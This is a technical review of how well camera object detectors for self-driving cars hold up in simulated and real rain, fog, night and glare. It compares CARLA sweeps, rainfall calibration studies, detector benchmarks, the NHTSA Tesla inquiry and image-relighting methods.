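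Neither program can add water to the road, so Gamerdinger and colleagues used CARLA's, which they judged detailed and realistic enough. Given the faults described above, a tester should check that the water appears.

Gamerdinger and colleagues' dataset has three rain levels, labelled 10, 20 and 40 millimetres per hour. Each scenario comes in a sunny version and a rainy daytime version, and some also have a night version in medium rain. Each scenario seems to have only one daytime rain level, so this isn't a sweep. Gamerdinger and colleagues define how to score detectors on the images but don't report any detector's results in rain.

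That approach would suit a sweep that separates the four effects. A tester could take one dry scene and add the streaks, the drops on the glass, CARLA's wet road and a veil separately, then all four together. If the combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses, the effects interact.

### What a rainfall rate means

A label in millimetres per hour can be wrong even when the water is real, though it looks more trustworthy than a slider value. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) examines this problem in simulated rainfall, the paper's term for water sprayed from nozzles at test facilities. It cites measurements from the ROADVIEW research project at two such facilities. At CARISSMA's outdoor rain field, settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. At PAVIN, a French fog and rain platform,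 a setting of 175 produced about 139, but a setting of 17 produced slightly more than 17.

The average rate also leaves out the size and speed of the drops. In one lidar experiment that Xia and colleagues describe, target detection worsened as artificial rain increased, then partly recovered at 120 millimetres per hour. The experimenters attributed this recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and the spray pattern. A tester who plotted those results against the nominal rate might wrongly conclude that targets are easier to detect in very heavy rain than in moderate rain.

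Xia and colleagues therefore rate the whole path along which a sensor looks or drives. They measured the rain at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long under three nozzles. At each point, a laser instrument recorded the rainfall rate and sorted the drops by size and speed, with 32 classes of each. They compared these measurements with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain, collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China.

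The method has four steps:

1. For each point on a path, average the natural samples with nearly the same rainfall rate, and compare the two tables of drops. The result is a realism score, which falls if the spray contains combinations of size and speed that natural rain lacks.
2. Average the rainfall rates along the path, giving realistic points more weight. This is the *equivalent rainfall*, Σ(*wᵢRᵢ*) / Σ*wᵢ*, where *Rᵢ* is the rate at a point and *wᵢ* its realism score.
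3. Calculate the uncertainty of that average from the variation along the path, and widen it if the realism is low.
4. Place a dummy on the path, record it with a lidar, and widen the uncertainty again if the readings fall outside the range seen in natural rain.

Suppose a path has two points, one with rainfall of 10 millimetres per hour and a realism of 0.6, the other with 20 millimetres per hour and a realism of 0.2. The plain average is 15 millimetres per hour, but the equivalent rainfall weights each point by its realism, giving (10 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2), or 12.5 millimetres per hour.

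They applied the method to five parallel paths and a sixth between the fourth and fifth, all under one setting that the facility called "drizzle":

| Path | Plain average, mm/h | Equivalent rainfall, mm/h | Realism, averaged over the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
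| V | 6.4 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

The average rain rate varied by a factor of 2.5 across a strip little wider than a car, and all the rates were far above drizzle. The spray contained too many small, slow drops, especially on the two wettest paths. Xia and colleagues recommend Paths IV and VI, which had steady rain, middling realism and lidar readings close to those in natural rain. Path V had the most realistic drops, but the lidar recorded more points on the dummy than in natural rain of the same intensity.

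The evidence against trusting nominal rain rates is strong, but the support for this particular method is weaker. Choosing paths by simple measures of how evenly the rain fell gave the same two. The uncertainty of 0.31 for Path IV applies only to the average rate, and rates at individual points typically differed from that average by about 1.9. The results cover one setting at one facility, and the check used a lidar rather than a camera.

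CARLA's rain would do badly on the first step because its drops all fall at the same speed, whereas larger drops fall faster in natural rain. But the comparison in the fourth step is more relevant to a simulator, because a detector responds to the image. Xia and colleagues suggest that this comparison could use the sharpness or contrast of a target in camera images, or a detector's confidence, although lighting and exposure affect these more than they affect lidar.

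The RainSense dataset of natural-rain recordings includes camera images of dummies at 20 and 40 metres. A tester could reproduce that layout in CARLA, match the light and exposure, and find the precipitation setting that gives the same loss of contrast as natural rain of 10 millimetres per hour. If the two dummies need different settings, the effect of CARLA's rain doesn't change with distance as it does in natural rain, and no single setting corresponds to that rate. RainSense stops at 20 millimetres per hour, so testers can't use it to calibrate most of the rain levels in the YOLO test, which went up to 100.

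## Which conditions recur as failures across detectors

A condition recurs as a failure when different detectors fail in the same cells of a sweep. To find these cells, a tester runs every detector on the same frames and compares where each one fails. The comparison works best when each detector is judged against its own score in clear daylight, for example by counting a cell as a failure if recall there falls below 70 percent of that score. If all detectors had the same fixed limit, a weak one would fail almost everywhere and seem to share every other detector's failures.

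Suppose detectors A, B and C run on a small grid of three sun positions and four fog levels, and fail in these cells:

| | No fog | Thin fog | Medium fog | Thick fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | none | none | none | A |
| Low sun | C | none | B | A, B, C |
| Night | none | B | A, B | A, B, C |

At least one detector fails in seven cells, and all three fail in two, so their overlap, measured as intersection over union, is 2/7, or 0.29. If A's four failures, B's five and C's three fell at random over the twelve cells, all three detectors would share 12 × (4/12) × (5/12) × (3/12), or about 0.4 cells on average, and would share two or more about 4 percent of the time. The real chance is somewhat higher because failures tend to occur in neighbouring cells. Thick fog under a low sun or at night therefore looks hard for detectors in general, while the failure under a low sun without fog is a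 problem with C.

Adding detectors can only shrink the set of cells where every detector fails and enlarge the set where at least one does, so the overlap falls. With more than three or four detectors, reporting how many fail in each cell is more informative.

Patel, Agrawal and Nguyen (2024) give enough detail in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Object Detectors in Adverse Weather Conditions* to try this on real detectors. They added eight simulated weather and lighting conditions to 9,700 street photographs and ran eight versions of YOLO on the results. They list no clear-weather scores, so the simplest approach is to list each detector's two worst conditions. Fog with snow is on all eight lists. The other condition is fog with rain for four detectors and shadow with sun flare for the other four. One of the three conditions listed is therefore common to every detector, an overlap of 1/3. If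 each detector's two worst conditions were random, the chance of any condition appearing on all eight lists would be about 1 in 8,000.

The size of the loss depends on the detector, though. In fog with snow, the three smallest networks scored between 0.23 and 0.27 and the five larger ones between 0.51 and 0.53.

Patel and colleagues had no hand-drawn boxes, so they used those that another YOLO version, YOLOv5s, drew on the clean photographs. The scores therefore measure agreement with YOLOv5s, including its mistakes. The table also gives the smallest and largest versions of YOLOv5 identical scores in three conditions, which looks like a copying error.

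### Five detectors and one stop sign

In the NIST sweep, Vassilev and colleagues ran five detectors on every frame: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR. All five were trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The sweep paired 243 combinations of weather and sun with four versions of the scene. The stop sign was in full view, slightly hidden by a parked ambulance, moderately hidden by it, or in front of a fire truck that camouflaged it. This gave 972 scenes (printed as 9726 in some copies, because a footnote mark follows the number). A second set of 1,056 scenes used the full range of CARLA's settings and added trees, bushes, poles and altered signs.

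For each distance, the researchers set any confidence below 0.20 to zero and averaged the confidences of the five detectors. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign and remain at or above that level. This average doesn't show how many detectors failed. An average of 0.40 could come from all five detectors reporting 0.40, or from two reporting 1.00 and three reporting zero. If one detector misses the sign completely, the other four need an average of 0.94 to pass.

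Vassilev and colleagues conclude that fog density and sun altitude mattered most. They illustrate this only with YOLOv8 but report similar trends for the other detectors. YOLOv8's confidence fell steadily as fog density rose to 67 percent, whether or not anything hid the sign. That suggests they used CARLA's older, denser fog, in which the sign would keep about 44 percent of its contrast at 25.55 metres. With CARLA's current fog code, it would keep 92 percent, so such a steady decline would be surprising.

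Vassilev and colleagues' evidence on combinations of conditions is a heatmap of how much the scores vary, which is highest in dense fog at night. Variation is a poor guide to which conditions recur as failures, because when every detector misses the sign, all the scores are zero and so is the variation. The worst combinations can therefore look harmless. For this reason, they treat a low average with little variation as a sign that all the detectors are failing together.

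They describe eight scenes in detail, which allow a rough check of how much the weather mattered:

| Stop sign | Weather and light | Average at 25.55 m | Where the average reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind an ambulance | Clear day | 0 | About 13.5 m |
| Behind an ambulance | Night, heavy rain | Near 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Behind an ambulance | Day, heavy rain, some cloud | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
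| Behind an ambulance | Night, cloud, some rain and fog | Near 0 | 11 to 12 m |
| Partly behind a tree | Heaviest rain and cloud, 57% fog, sun at 10° | 0.70 | 19.5 m, then unstable until about 8 m |
| Altered | Clear day, sun at 75° | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered | "Sun glare", sun at -10° | 0.40 | By 19.5 m, then unstable until about 8 m |
| Altered | 71% fog, sun at 10° | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

In the ambulance scenes, the obstruction delayed detection more than the weather did. With the sign in full view on a clear day, the average passed 0.75 well before 25.55 metres, so the ambulance alone delayed that point by at least 12 metres. Bad weather delayed it by another 1 to 2.5 metres. At 30 miles per hour, the ambulance added about 0.9 seconds and the weather less than 0.2 seconds.

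Weather could still be harmful. The ambulance hides part of the sign until the car is close, and by then the sign is so large in the image that rain and fog have little effect. All eight scenes have a hidden or altered sign, so none of them shows how much bad weather delays the detection of an ordinary sign in full view. The type of obstruction matters too. The tree scene had the worst weather of the eight, yet its average at 25.55 metres was 0.70, just short of a pass, compared with zero behind the ambulance on a clear day.

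The glare scene is weak evidence that glare causes failures. The altered sign scored 0.40 at the stopping distance with or without glare, and in both scenes confidence dropped at around 30 metres and again at 16.5 metres. The changes to the sign's contrast, texture and colour are a more likely cause of the low confidence. The published sun angle of -10 degrees also puts the sun below the horizon, so either the angle is wrong or the scene shows dusk without direct sunlight.

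Fog had a much clearer effect on the same altered sign. The average at 25.55 metres fell from 0.40 to 0.02, so practically no detector found it. This is the study's best example of all five detectors failing together in bad weather. But the sun was also lower, at 10 degrees instead of 75, so the fog may not account for the whole drop.

Vassilev and colleagues also made two drives in a real car, with a person standing in front of part of the sign. At 25 miles per hour, the average stayed at zero until the car was inside its 19-metre stopping distance, and reached 0.75 just before 13 metres, close to the 13.5 metres for the ambulance in CARLA. At 10 miles per hour, the average passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres and recovered at about 7 metres, a metre before the car had to brake. The drives support the simulator's results for hidden signs, but did not include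 fog, rain or darkness.

The study doesn't list the failing cells for each detector, so readers can't calculate the overlap. But the code is public, so a tester could rerun the sweep and save the five scores separately.

### Detectors trained only on clear days

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether failures recur across detectors, because it reports each detector's results separately. Mahin and colleagues trained three YOLO networks, a DETR and a Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. They trained all five on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos, and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC, the bad-weather collection by Sakaridis and colleagues.

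Night was the worst condition for all five detectors and fog the mildest. Those results average four classes of object, and some classes are tiny. The night images contain only 22 trucks and the fog images only 23 buses. Recalculating the losses from the published scores for cars and people alone gives a different picture:

| Condition | Loss of mAP, all four classes | Loss of mAP, cars and people only |
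|---|---|---|
| Night | 50 to 63% | 27 to 39% |
| Rain | 19 to 35% | 13 to 19% |
| Snow | 16 to 24% | 1 to 5% |
| Fog | 0 to 3% | 3 to 11% |

Night still ranks first and rain second for every detector, so that part of the ranking doesn't depend on a few trucks. Fog and snow swap places for every detector. Buses happened to score higher in the fog images than on clear days, which hid a loss of 9 to 13 percent for people.

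Even so, fog did far less harm here than in the NIST sweep. The real fog may have been thinner, but Mahin and colleagues don't give its visibility. The labels probably matter too, because a simulator's ground truth includes cars hidden by fog, while people who label real images may leave them out. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from what each study counts as a miss.

The DETR network lost the most in all four conditions, though only narrowly in one. Its clear-day mAP was already low, at 0.28 compared with 0.68 for the best YOLO network, so its larger losses may reflect poor training more than its design.

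Mahin and colleagues also measured *calibration error*, the average gap between a detector's confidence and how often it is right. It was at most 0.02 for the YOLO networks, 0.20 to 0.28 for Faster R-CNN and 0.44 to 0.58 for DETR. If the NIST detectors differ in the same way, their average confidence combines scores that aren't comparable. The two sets of detectors were trained differently, so the differences among the NIST detectors may be smaller.

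### Where the first failure occurs

In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) applied seven artificial effects to each of 100 photographs, 60 of them from dashboard cameras, and raised the strength of each effect from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.025. The *first failure coefficient* is the lowest strength at which the detector's output changes. It is averaged across photographs, and a higher average means the detector tolerates stronger effects before it fails.

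Darkening barely affected the four detectors (two YOLO versions, Faster R-CNN and a model from the Detectron2 library), which averaged between 0.89 and 0.99. This conflicts with the large losses at night in ACDC, but darkening a daytime photograph imitates night poorly because it dims the whole picture and leaves out street lamps, headlights, motion blur and the extra noise of a real camera.

The scoring also made darkness look easier, because Pettersen and Zhu scored only the object that the detector recognised best, which is usually large and clear. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake darkened real photographs in a similar way but scored every labelled person. Their detector, a DETR trained on COCO, steadily lost recall as the pictures got darker. The two results are compatible if, as a picture darkens, detectors miss small and distant people long before they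 miss the most obvious object.

Comparing coefficients across conditions makes little sense, because a strength of 0.4 for rain and 0.4 for fog have no common unit. Detectors can be compared fairly within one condition, and Faster R-CNN performed best in all seven. The gap was widest for brightening, where Faster R-CNN output the same result for every photograph even at full strength, while the other three detectors failed at average strengths of 0.17 to 0.25. Overexposure is therefore a recurring failure for three of the four detectors, at least for the most obvious object in each picture.

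The first failure in a sweep also doesn't show where the failures end. With artificial snow, the confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply at the lowest strength, then rose again as the snow got heavier. Real snow is very unlikely to have this effect, and Pettersen and Zhu attribute the sudden drops to the software that draws the effects.

### Midnight rain, and pedestrians in fog

Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues tested a car detector on images from the game Grand Theft Auto V in *Scenic* (2018), the paper that introduced the scene-description language. They trained the detector on varied scenes, then tested it on one set generated at noon in sunshine and another at midnight in rain. Precision fell from 85.7 percent on the noon set to 72.8 percent on the midnight set, and recall fell from 94.3 to 92.8 percent.

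The detector still found nearly all the cars at midnight but drew many more boxes that matched nothing. For every 100 correct boxes, it drew about 17 false ones at noon and 37 at midnight. The midnight test set changed both darkness and rain, so it can't show which caused the false boxes. A sweep scored by recall alone would have almost entirely missed this problem. In the fog of Virtual KITTI, by contrast, Gaidon and colleagues found that recall fell sharply while precision hardly changed. Testers looking for recurring failures should therefore record missed objects and false detections separately, because two detectors can fail in opposite ways in the same cell.

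Pathiraja and colleagues tested the effect of fog in CARLA. They filled a town with one of ten pedestrian types at a time and recorded roughly 1,000 images for each type and weather setting. Detection got worse as the fog thickened from 0 to 100 percent, and DETR consistently detected children worst. Gender and skin tone made little difference, perhaps because CARLA's pedestrians are almost fully clothed.

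The largest gap in recall between body sizes was 9.45 percentage points in clear air, 3.24 at 75 percent fog and 4.95 at 100 percent. Detection got worse for every body size in fog, so the smaller gap does not show an improvement in fairness. The difference between children and adults disappeared close to the car, which suggests that much of it comes from how few pixels a distant child covers.

### Where the studies agree

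| Condition | Study and images | Detectors | Loss | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | Mahin and colleagues, real streets | Three YOLO, Faster R-CNN, DETR | 50 to 63% of mAP | |
| Night | Pettersen and Zhu, darkened photographs | Two YOLO, Faster R-CNN, Detectron2 | First failure at 0.89 to 0.99 | Much milder than on real streets |
| Night with rain | *Scenic*, video game | One car detector | 1.5 points of recall, 12.9 of precision | False boxes, few extra misses |
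| Fog | Vassilev and colleagues, CARLA | Two YOLO, three of the DETR family | Confidence in an altered sign from 0.40 to 0.02 | Sun also lower |
| Fog | *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, CARLA | DETR | Recall falls as fog thickens | |
| Fog | Mahin and colleagues, real streets | Three YOLO, Faster R-CNN, DETR | 0 to 3% of mAP | Much milder than in CARLA |
| Fog with snow | Patel and colleagues, altered photographs | Eight YOLO | Among the two worst conditions for all eight | |
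| Rain | Mahin and colleagues, real streets | Three YOLO, Faster R-CNN, DETR | 19 to 35% of mAP | |
| Snow | Mahin and colleagues, real streets | Three YOLO, Faster R-CNN, DETR | 16 to 24% of mAP | 1 to 5% for cars and people |
| Glare | Vassilev and colleagues, CARLA | Two YOLO, three of the DETR family | None at the stopping distance | Sun below the horizon |
| Sun flare | Pettersen and Zhu, altered photographs | Two YOLO, Faster R-CNN, Detectron2 | First failure at 0.50 to 0.84 | |

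The evidence for a recurring failure is strongest for night, when detectors with three different designs lost the most performance on real images. Fog is a recurring failure in CARLA, but its effect on real streets depends heavily on its thickness and which objects are labeled. The evidence on glare is too mixed to rank it, and Openpilot stopped more safely in CARLA with a low sun ahead.

### Shared training

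Detectors can fail together because they were trained on similar images. The five NIST detectors were all trained on COCO, and so was the DETR that Pathiraja and colleagues tested. If COCO contains few stop signs in fog, none of these networks had much chance to learn to recognize them, and their shared failure reflects a gap in one dataset. They also belong to only two families. If the five NIST detectors' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across scenes, the formula for effective sample size shows that they provide as much evidence as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent detectors.

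Mahin and colleagues deliberately left night and bad weather out of the training data, so their results show what happens to detectors trained only on clear daytime images. The results can't establish that night is hard for a detector trained on plenty of night images.

There is good evidence that training data affects where detectors fail. Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues suspected that their game detector did badly at midnight because rain was rarer than sunshine in its training images. They didn't test this, but in *Scenic* they ran a similar experiment with cars that partly hide one another. Replacing 250 of 5,000 training images with such scenes raised precision on scenes of this kind from 62.8 to 68.9 percent, averaged over eight training runs, and performance on ordinary scenes stayed the same. Chaar and Weidl's fog-trained detector, which kept most of its recall in thick fog, also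 suggests that training data matters.

Extra training doesn't help with every condition. Pettersen and Zhu also tested traffic cone detectors built by a university racing team. After training with artificial weather, the average first failure for sun flare rose from 0.65 to 0.93, but for snow it fell from 0.72 to 0.70 at best. The training and the test used the same kinds of artificial effect, so the detectors may have improved on those effects without improving in real weather.

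### Shared images

Detectors may also fail together because the renderer produced faulty images, so a shared failure can rule out a quirk of one network but not a rendering error. For example, all four of Pettersen and Zhu's detectors failed on the snow effect at its lowest strength, despite their different designs, because the images they received were faulty.

CARLA's cloud setting could produce misleading results in the same way. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that heavy cloud may act like low light, but Pathiraja and colleagues noticed that raising the cloud setting in CARLA darkened the sky and brightened the surroundings. They judged the setting less useful for their analysis. A detector could do better under simulated clouds for a reason unrelated to real clouds, and every other detector tested in that version of CARLA would probably do better too.

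A small experiment could help show whether a failure comes from the training, the simulator's rendering or the condition itself. A tester would train one YOLO network and one DETR on clear days only, train a second copy of each on mixed weather, and test all four in CARLA and on real images. If only the clear-day copies fail, the cause is the training. If all four fail in CARLA but do well on real images of similar visibility, the simulator is the likely cause. If both networks fail with both kinds of training and on both kinds of image, that would be strong evidence that the condition itself is hard.

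### Confounding in real images

Real images avoid the renderer's errors, but other factors that affect the score vary along with the weather, a problem called *confounding*. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found an example when they ran five lidar detectors on two collections of winter drives and sorted the frames by the amount of falling snow. Accuracy rose as the snowfall got heavier, for detectors of several different designs.

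Yang and Bos filtered the snowflakes out of the data to see whether the falling snow was responsible. In the collection with the heaviest snow, this raised accuracy by 6.7 percent on average, so the flakes had been lowering it. But accuracy still rose from the light-snow frames to the heavy-snow ones, because each car returned more laser points in heavier snow, which made it easier to detect. The correlation between snowfall and points per car was 0.82. Yang and Bos think snow lying on the cars made them larger and reflected the laser better.

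Mahin and colleagues used clear images from America and bad-weather images mainly from Switzerland, with different cameras, streets and vehicles, so weather may not be the only cause of a difference in detection results. For example, a bus in one collection may be closer or easier to recognise than a bus in the other. ACDC includes photographs of the same places in good and bad weather, and bounding boxes on the good-weather photographs would provide a fairer baseline.

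Confounding can reverse a result. In real photographs, Pathiraja and colleagues found that DETR detected people with lighter skin better. When they kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, DETR detected people with darker skin better by most of their measures. They concluded that the other people in an image affect the score, and moved to CARLA to control for this. Paired frames address the same problem in weather tests by keeping the scene the same while the weather changes.

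### Crashes in glare and fog

Evidence from the road comes from an ongoing investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla removed the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and relies on cameras. The inquiry opened in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility and covered about 2.4 million cars, according to a report by China's Xinhua news agency, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

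By July 2026, NHTSA's inquiry had grown to cover nine crashes and about 3.2 million cars, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays reporting by the American site Electrek. One crash was fatal and another caused an injury. In all nine, the system was on, and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' view. The inquiry had reached engineering analysis, the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall.

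On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 information requests, due 12 August. One is for test records and data related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". 快科技 reports that NHTSA thinks the document may show what Tesla knew about the weaknesses of a camera-only system. 试驾备忘录's *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an AI-generated article from 5 December 2026, gives the same number of crashes and doesn't mention a recall or a closure.

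Nine crashes aren't enough to estimate how much glare or fog raises the risk without knowing how far the cars drove in those conditions and the crash rate in clear weather. NHTSA chose these crashes because visibility was poor, so the absence of ordinary night driving from the list isn't evidence about the risk of driving at night. All nine involve one company's system, so they can't show whether the same conditions cause failures across detectors.

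Glare belongs in a sweep even though it looks mild in CARLA, which leaves out much of real glare. Dust is also worth testing. CARLA has a dust storm setting, but it wasn't one of the five settings Vassilev and colleagues varied.

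## Other ways to change the light on a fixed scene

CARLA's lamps and camera noise correspond only loosely to real light, and its streets look artificial even in good weather. Other methods can fix some of these problems, but they usually lack something CARLA provides, such as free control of the sun or an exact record of the scene.

### Light in physical units

*Ray tracing* follows the paths that light takes through a scene, where a game engine approximates them to save time. Zhenyi Liu and colleagues at Stanford University and Ford used it to build *ISETHDR*, a collection of 2,000 simulated scenes on country roads. For every pixel, the files record how much light of each wavelength reaches the camera. Producing a picture takes five steps:

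1. Build the scene with lamps that are glowing surfaces, each with a set beam angle. A spotlight that shines from a single point would light the road, but the camera wouldn't see a bright headlight.
2. Render the scene four times, lit only by the sky, only by headlights, only by street lamps, and only by other sources such as tail lights.
3. Add the four results together, each multiplied by a chosen weight. Light from separate sources simply adds up, so this needs no further ray tracing.
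4. Apply a lens model that calculates how the aperture, dust and scratches spread each point of light over the picture.
5. Apply a sensor model that turns the light into pixel values, including noise.

Because of the third step, sweeping artificial light takes very little computation. Ten levels for each of the four groups give 10,000 lighting conditions from four renderings. Suppose the headlights give a pedestrian's coat a luminance of 0.4 candelas per square metre and the road behind it 0.1, while the street lamps add 0.1 to the coat and 0.5 to the road. With the lamps at a fraction *w* of full strength, the coat has 0.4 + 0.1*w* and the road 0.1 + 0.5*w*. The two match at *w* = 0.75, so a tester can predict that dimming the lamps by a quarter will hide the pedestrian, then test the detector around that level. Moving the sun takes more computation, because the shadows change and the tester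 has to render the sky group again.

The sensor model adds the night-time image noise that CARLA lacks. On a road with a luminance of 1 to 10 candelas per square metre, a typical small pixel collects only a few dozen photons in 16 milliseconds, so the picture is noisy.

Liu and colleagues compared simulated night images with photographs from a Google Pixel 4a phone, at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. Longer exposures made a cyclist in the photographs and a motorcyclist in the simulation easier to see. At the longest exposure, flare from headlights behind the riders covered much of both. The comparison was by eye and the scenes weren't identical, but it suggests a longer exposure can fix one kind of night failure and cause another.

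Liu and colleagues also simulated a car camera sensor with two light detectors in each pixel, one 100 times less sensitive than the other. In a tunnel scene, this sensor kept contrast both inside the tunnel and at its bright exit, which supports the earlier suspicion that CARLA's single exposure causes artificial misses there. It also made the motorcyclist in the flare easier to see. Across the whole collection, though, the detection score for cars stayed at 0.39 and the score for people rose only from 0.224 to 0.244. They warn that averages can hide a benefit in the cases that matter.

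The scenes are static, so they can't show motion blur or a car's approach to a stop sign, and the four light groups don't include fog or rain. The lens model also leaves out reflections between lens elements. Each reflection is usually less than a ten-thousandth as bright as its source, but one from a headlight of 6,000 candelas per square metre (cd/m²) could still add as much as 0.6 cd/m², about the brightness of a dimly lit road.

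### Relighting recorded drives

Artists still have to model every tree and van in a ray-traced scene, so ray tracing doesn't make the contents realistic. *Neural Lighting Simulation for Urban Scenes* (Pun, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes LightSim, a system from the self-driving company Waabi that starts from recordings of real streets instead. LightSim builds a 3D model of the street from camera and lidar data, then stitches the camera images into a panorama and fills in the missing sky with a neural network. A second network estimates how bright the sun was, and the system calculates the sun's direction from GPS and the time of day.

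LightSim then renders the 3D model under the original sky and under a new one. These renderings look blurry, so a third network uses them only as a guide for repainting the original photograph.

Pun and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on 68 recordings from a city and tested it on 35 from a suburb with different light. Adding relit copies to the training images raised its mean average precision from 32.1 to 36.6 percent. A much simpler method, which only matches the overall colours of two images and doesn't move shadows, reached 35.1 percent, so two-thirds of the gain was possible without a model of light. The experiment measured the value of relit images for training, and it doesn't show that a detector would miss the same cars in a relit image as on a real street under that sun.

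A good realism score does not guarantee that the lighting is correct. Colour matching scored slightly better than LightSim on a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones, even though the shadows in the colour-matched images still pointed the wrong way.

LightSim can't fully remove strong shadows from sunny footage, because the 3D model treats them as dark patches on the road. In a sweep of sun angles, a car could therefore have two shadows, one from the original sun and one from the simulated sun. In an example with the sun shining into the camera, LightSim also couldn't remove the flare or restore the overexposed areas, where the camera had recorded only white. Footage of a drive into a low sun therefore can't be used to make a glare-free version for comparison. Footage from an overcast day should work better, since it has few hard shadows to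 remove.

LightSim also can't simulate street lamps or headlights, and it treats road surfaces as matte, so it isn't useful for night scenes or reflections on a wet road.

### Recolouring a reconstructed street

Shimomura, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *PAM-ToD*, avoid estimating the sun or the materials at all. They start from a *Gaussian splatting* model, which represents a street as a cloud of soft coloured blobs, about 1.5 million of them in this case. To change the time of day, they leave the blobs where they are and change only their colours:

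new colour = old colour × gain + added light

The gain brightens or darkens a surface, and the added light accounts for sources such as street lamps that come on at night. The method learns both from a few images of the same street at the new time. It then produces about 50 frames per second, while three generative methods in the same comparison took more than ten seconds per frame.

To check the result, Shimomura and colleagues made CARLA-ToD, a set of 14,400 paired CARLA images. It covers four driving scenes with the sun at 2 degrees ("morning"), 90 degrees ("noon") and -1 degree ("night"), each with and without traffic.

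When the simulator is the reference, a perfect score means only that the method matches CARLA. An earlier version of CARLA's Unreal Engine 5 code made the sun 19 times too dim at an altitude of 3 degrees, and a method that copied this error exactly would have scored perfectly. What counts as night also depends on the version. Zhou and colleagues found that in the Unreal Engine 4 versions, the scene is dark whenever the sun's altitude is below zero. In the current Unreal Engine 5 code, the sun has dimmed by only about two and a half stops at -1 degree, so that setting produces early dusk.

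The remaining errors are large enough to affect detection. When the method turned noon into night using eight sets of reference images, it scored 26.1 decibels on new views, which corresponds to a typical error of 255 × 10^(-26.1/20), or about 13 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. In the earlier example of an underexposed street, a dark jacket differed from the road by only about 6 levels. An error could hide the pedestrian or make them stand out if it shifts the jacket and the road by different amounts, but an equal shift does no harm.

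Shimomura and colleagues compared images but did not compare detections. CARLA-ToD includes the 3D box of every moving object, so a tester could run a detector on both the CARLA frames and the recoloured ones and count how often it misses the same objects.

Shadows are the most likely cause of disagreement. A car 1.5 metres high casts a shadow 43 metres long when the sun is 2 degrees above the horizon, and almost none when the sun is overhead. PAM-ToD doesn't calculate where a shadow falls, and Shimomura and colleagues say it handles sharp shadow edges and reflections poorly. Each blob of road also keeps the same gain throughout a drive, so a new shadow can't follow a moving car.

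### Making CARLA frames look real

*CARLA2Real* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2025) keeps CARLA's scene and uses a neural network to change the look of each rendered frame. The network takes the frame and the engine's *G-buffers* as input. G-buffers are per-pixel maps of depth, surface direction and material. The network learns to imitate the photographs in a real dataset and runs at 13 frames per second on a high-end graphics card.

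They tested the effect on semantic segmentation, the labelling of every pixel by class. A network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from German cities, had an average intersection over union of 51.5 percent on real Cityscapes images. On CARLA images it did much worse, but repainting helped:

| CARLA map | Original frames | Repainted frames |
|---|---|---|
| Town 10 | 28.2% | 34.6% |
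| Town 1 | 34.7% | 44.0% |

Repainting therefore closed about a quarter of the gap to real images in Town 10 and just over half in Town 1. This suggests that some failures in an ordinary CARLA sweep come from the simulator's artificial look. The test used only daytime scenes in moderate weather, so it doesn't show whether the same holds at dusk or in fog.

In a lighting sweep, the network may also change the light that the sweep is meant to control. Cityscapes contains only daylight photographs taken in good weather. Pasios and Nikolaidis report that frames repainted in its style have darker colours and more grey clouds, while those in the style of KITTI have a very bright sky. If a tester lowers the sun to 5 degrees, the network might turn the sunset into an ordinary grey afternoon, and a pass would not show that the detector works at sunset. The risk is greater at night because Unreal Engine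 4 has no buffer that marks which surfaces emit light.

A tester can check for this by undoing the gamma and comparing the brightness of the same sunlit and shaded patches of road before and after repainting. If the sunlit patch was eight times as bright as the shaded one and is now only four times as bright, the network has weakened the shadow that the sweep was meant to test.

*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) combines CARLA with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce training images. CARLA replays the same drive in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness, and the diffusion model makes the frames more realistic. It improves the look of wet roads and can add snow, which CARLA doesn't offer. If a detector misses a car on one of these wet roads during a sweep, the cause could be CARLA's rain setting or the way the diffusion model rendered the road.

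### Painting weather onto photographs

An overlay starts from a real photograph and adds the weather with a formula. Foggy Cityscapes, for example, applies Koschmieder's law to clear Cityscapes images. An overlay can turn one labelled photograph into twenty levels of fog within seconds, without changing anything else in the picture. By contrast, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a test set of real fog photographs, has only 101 images.

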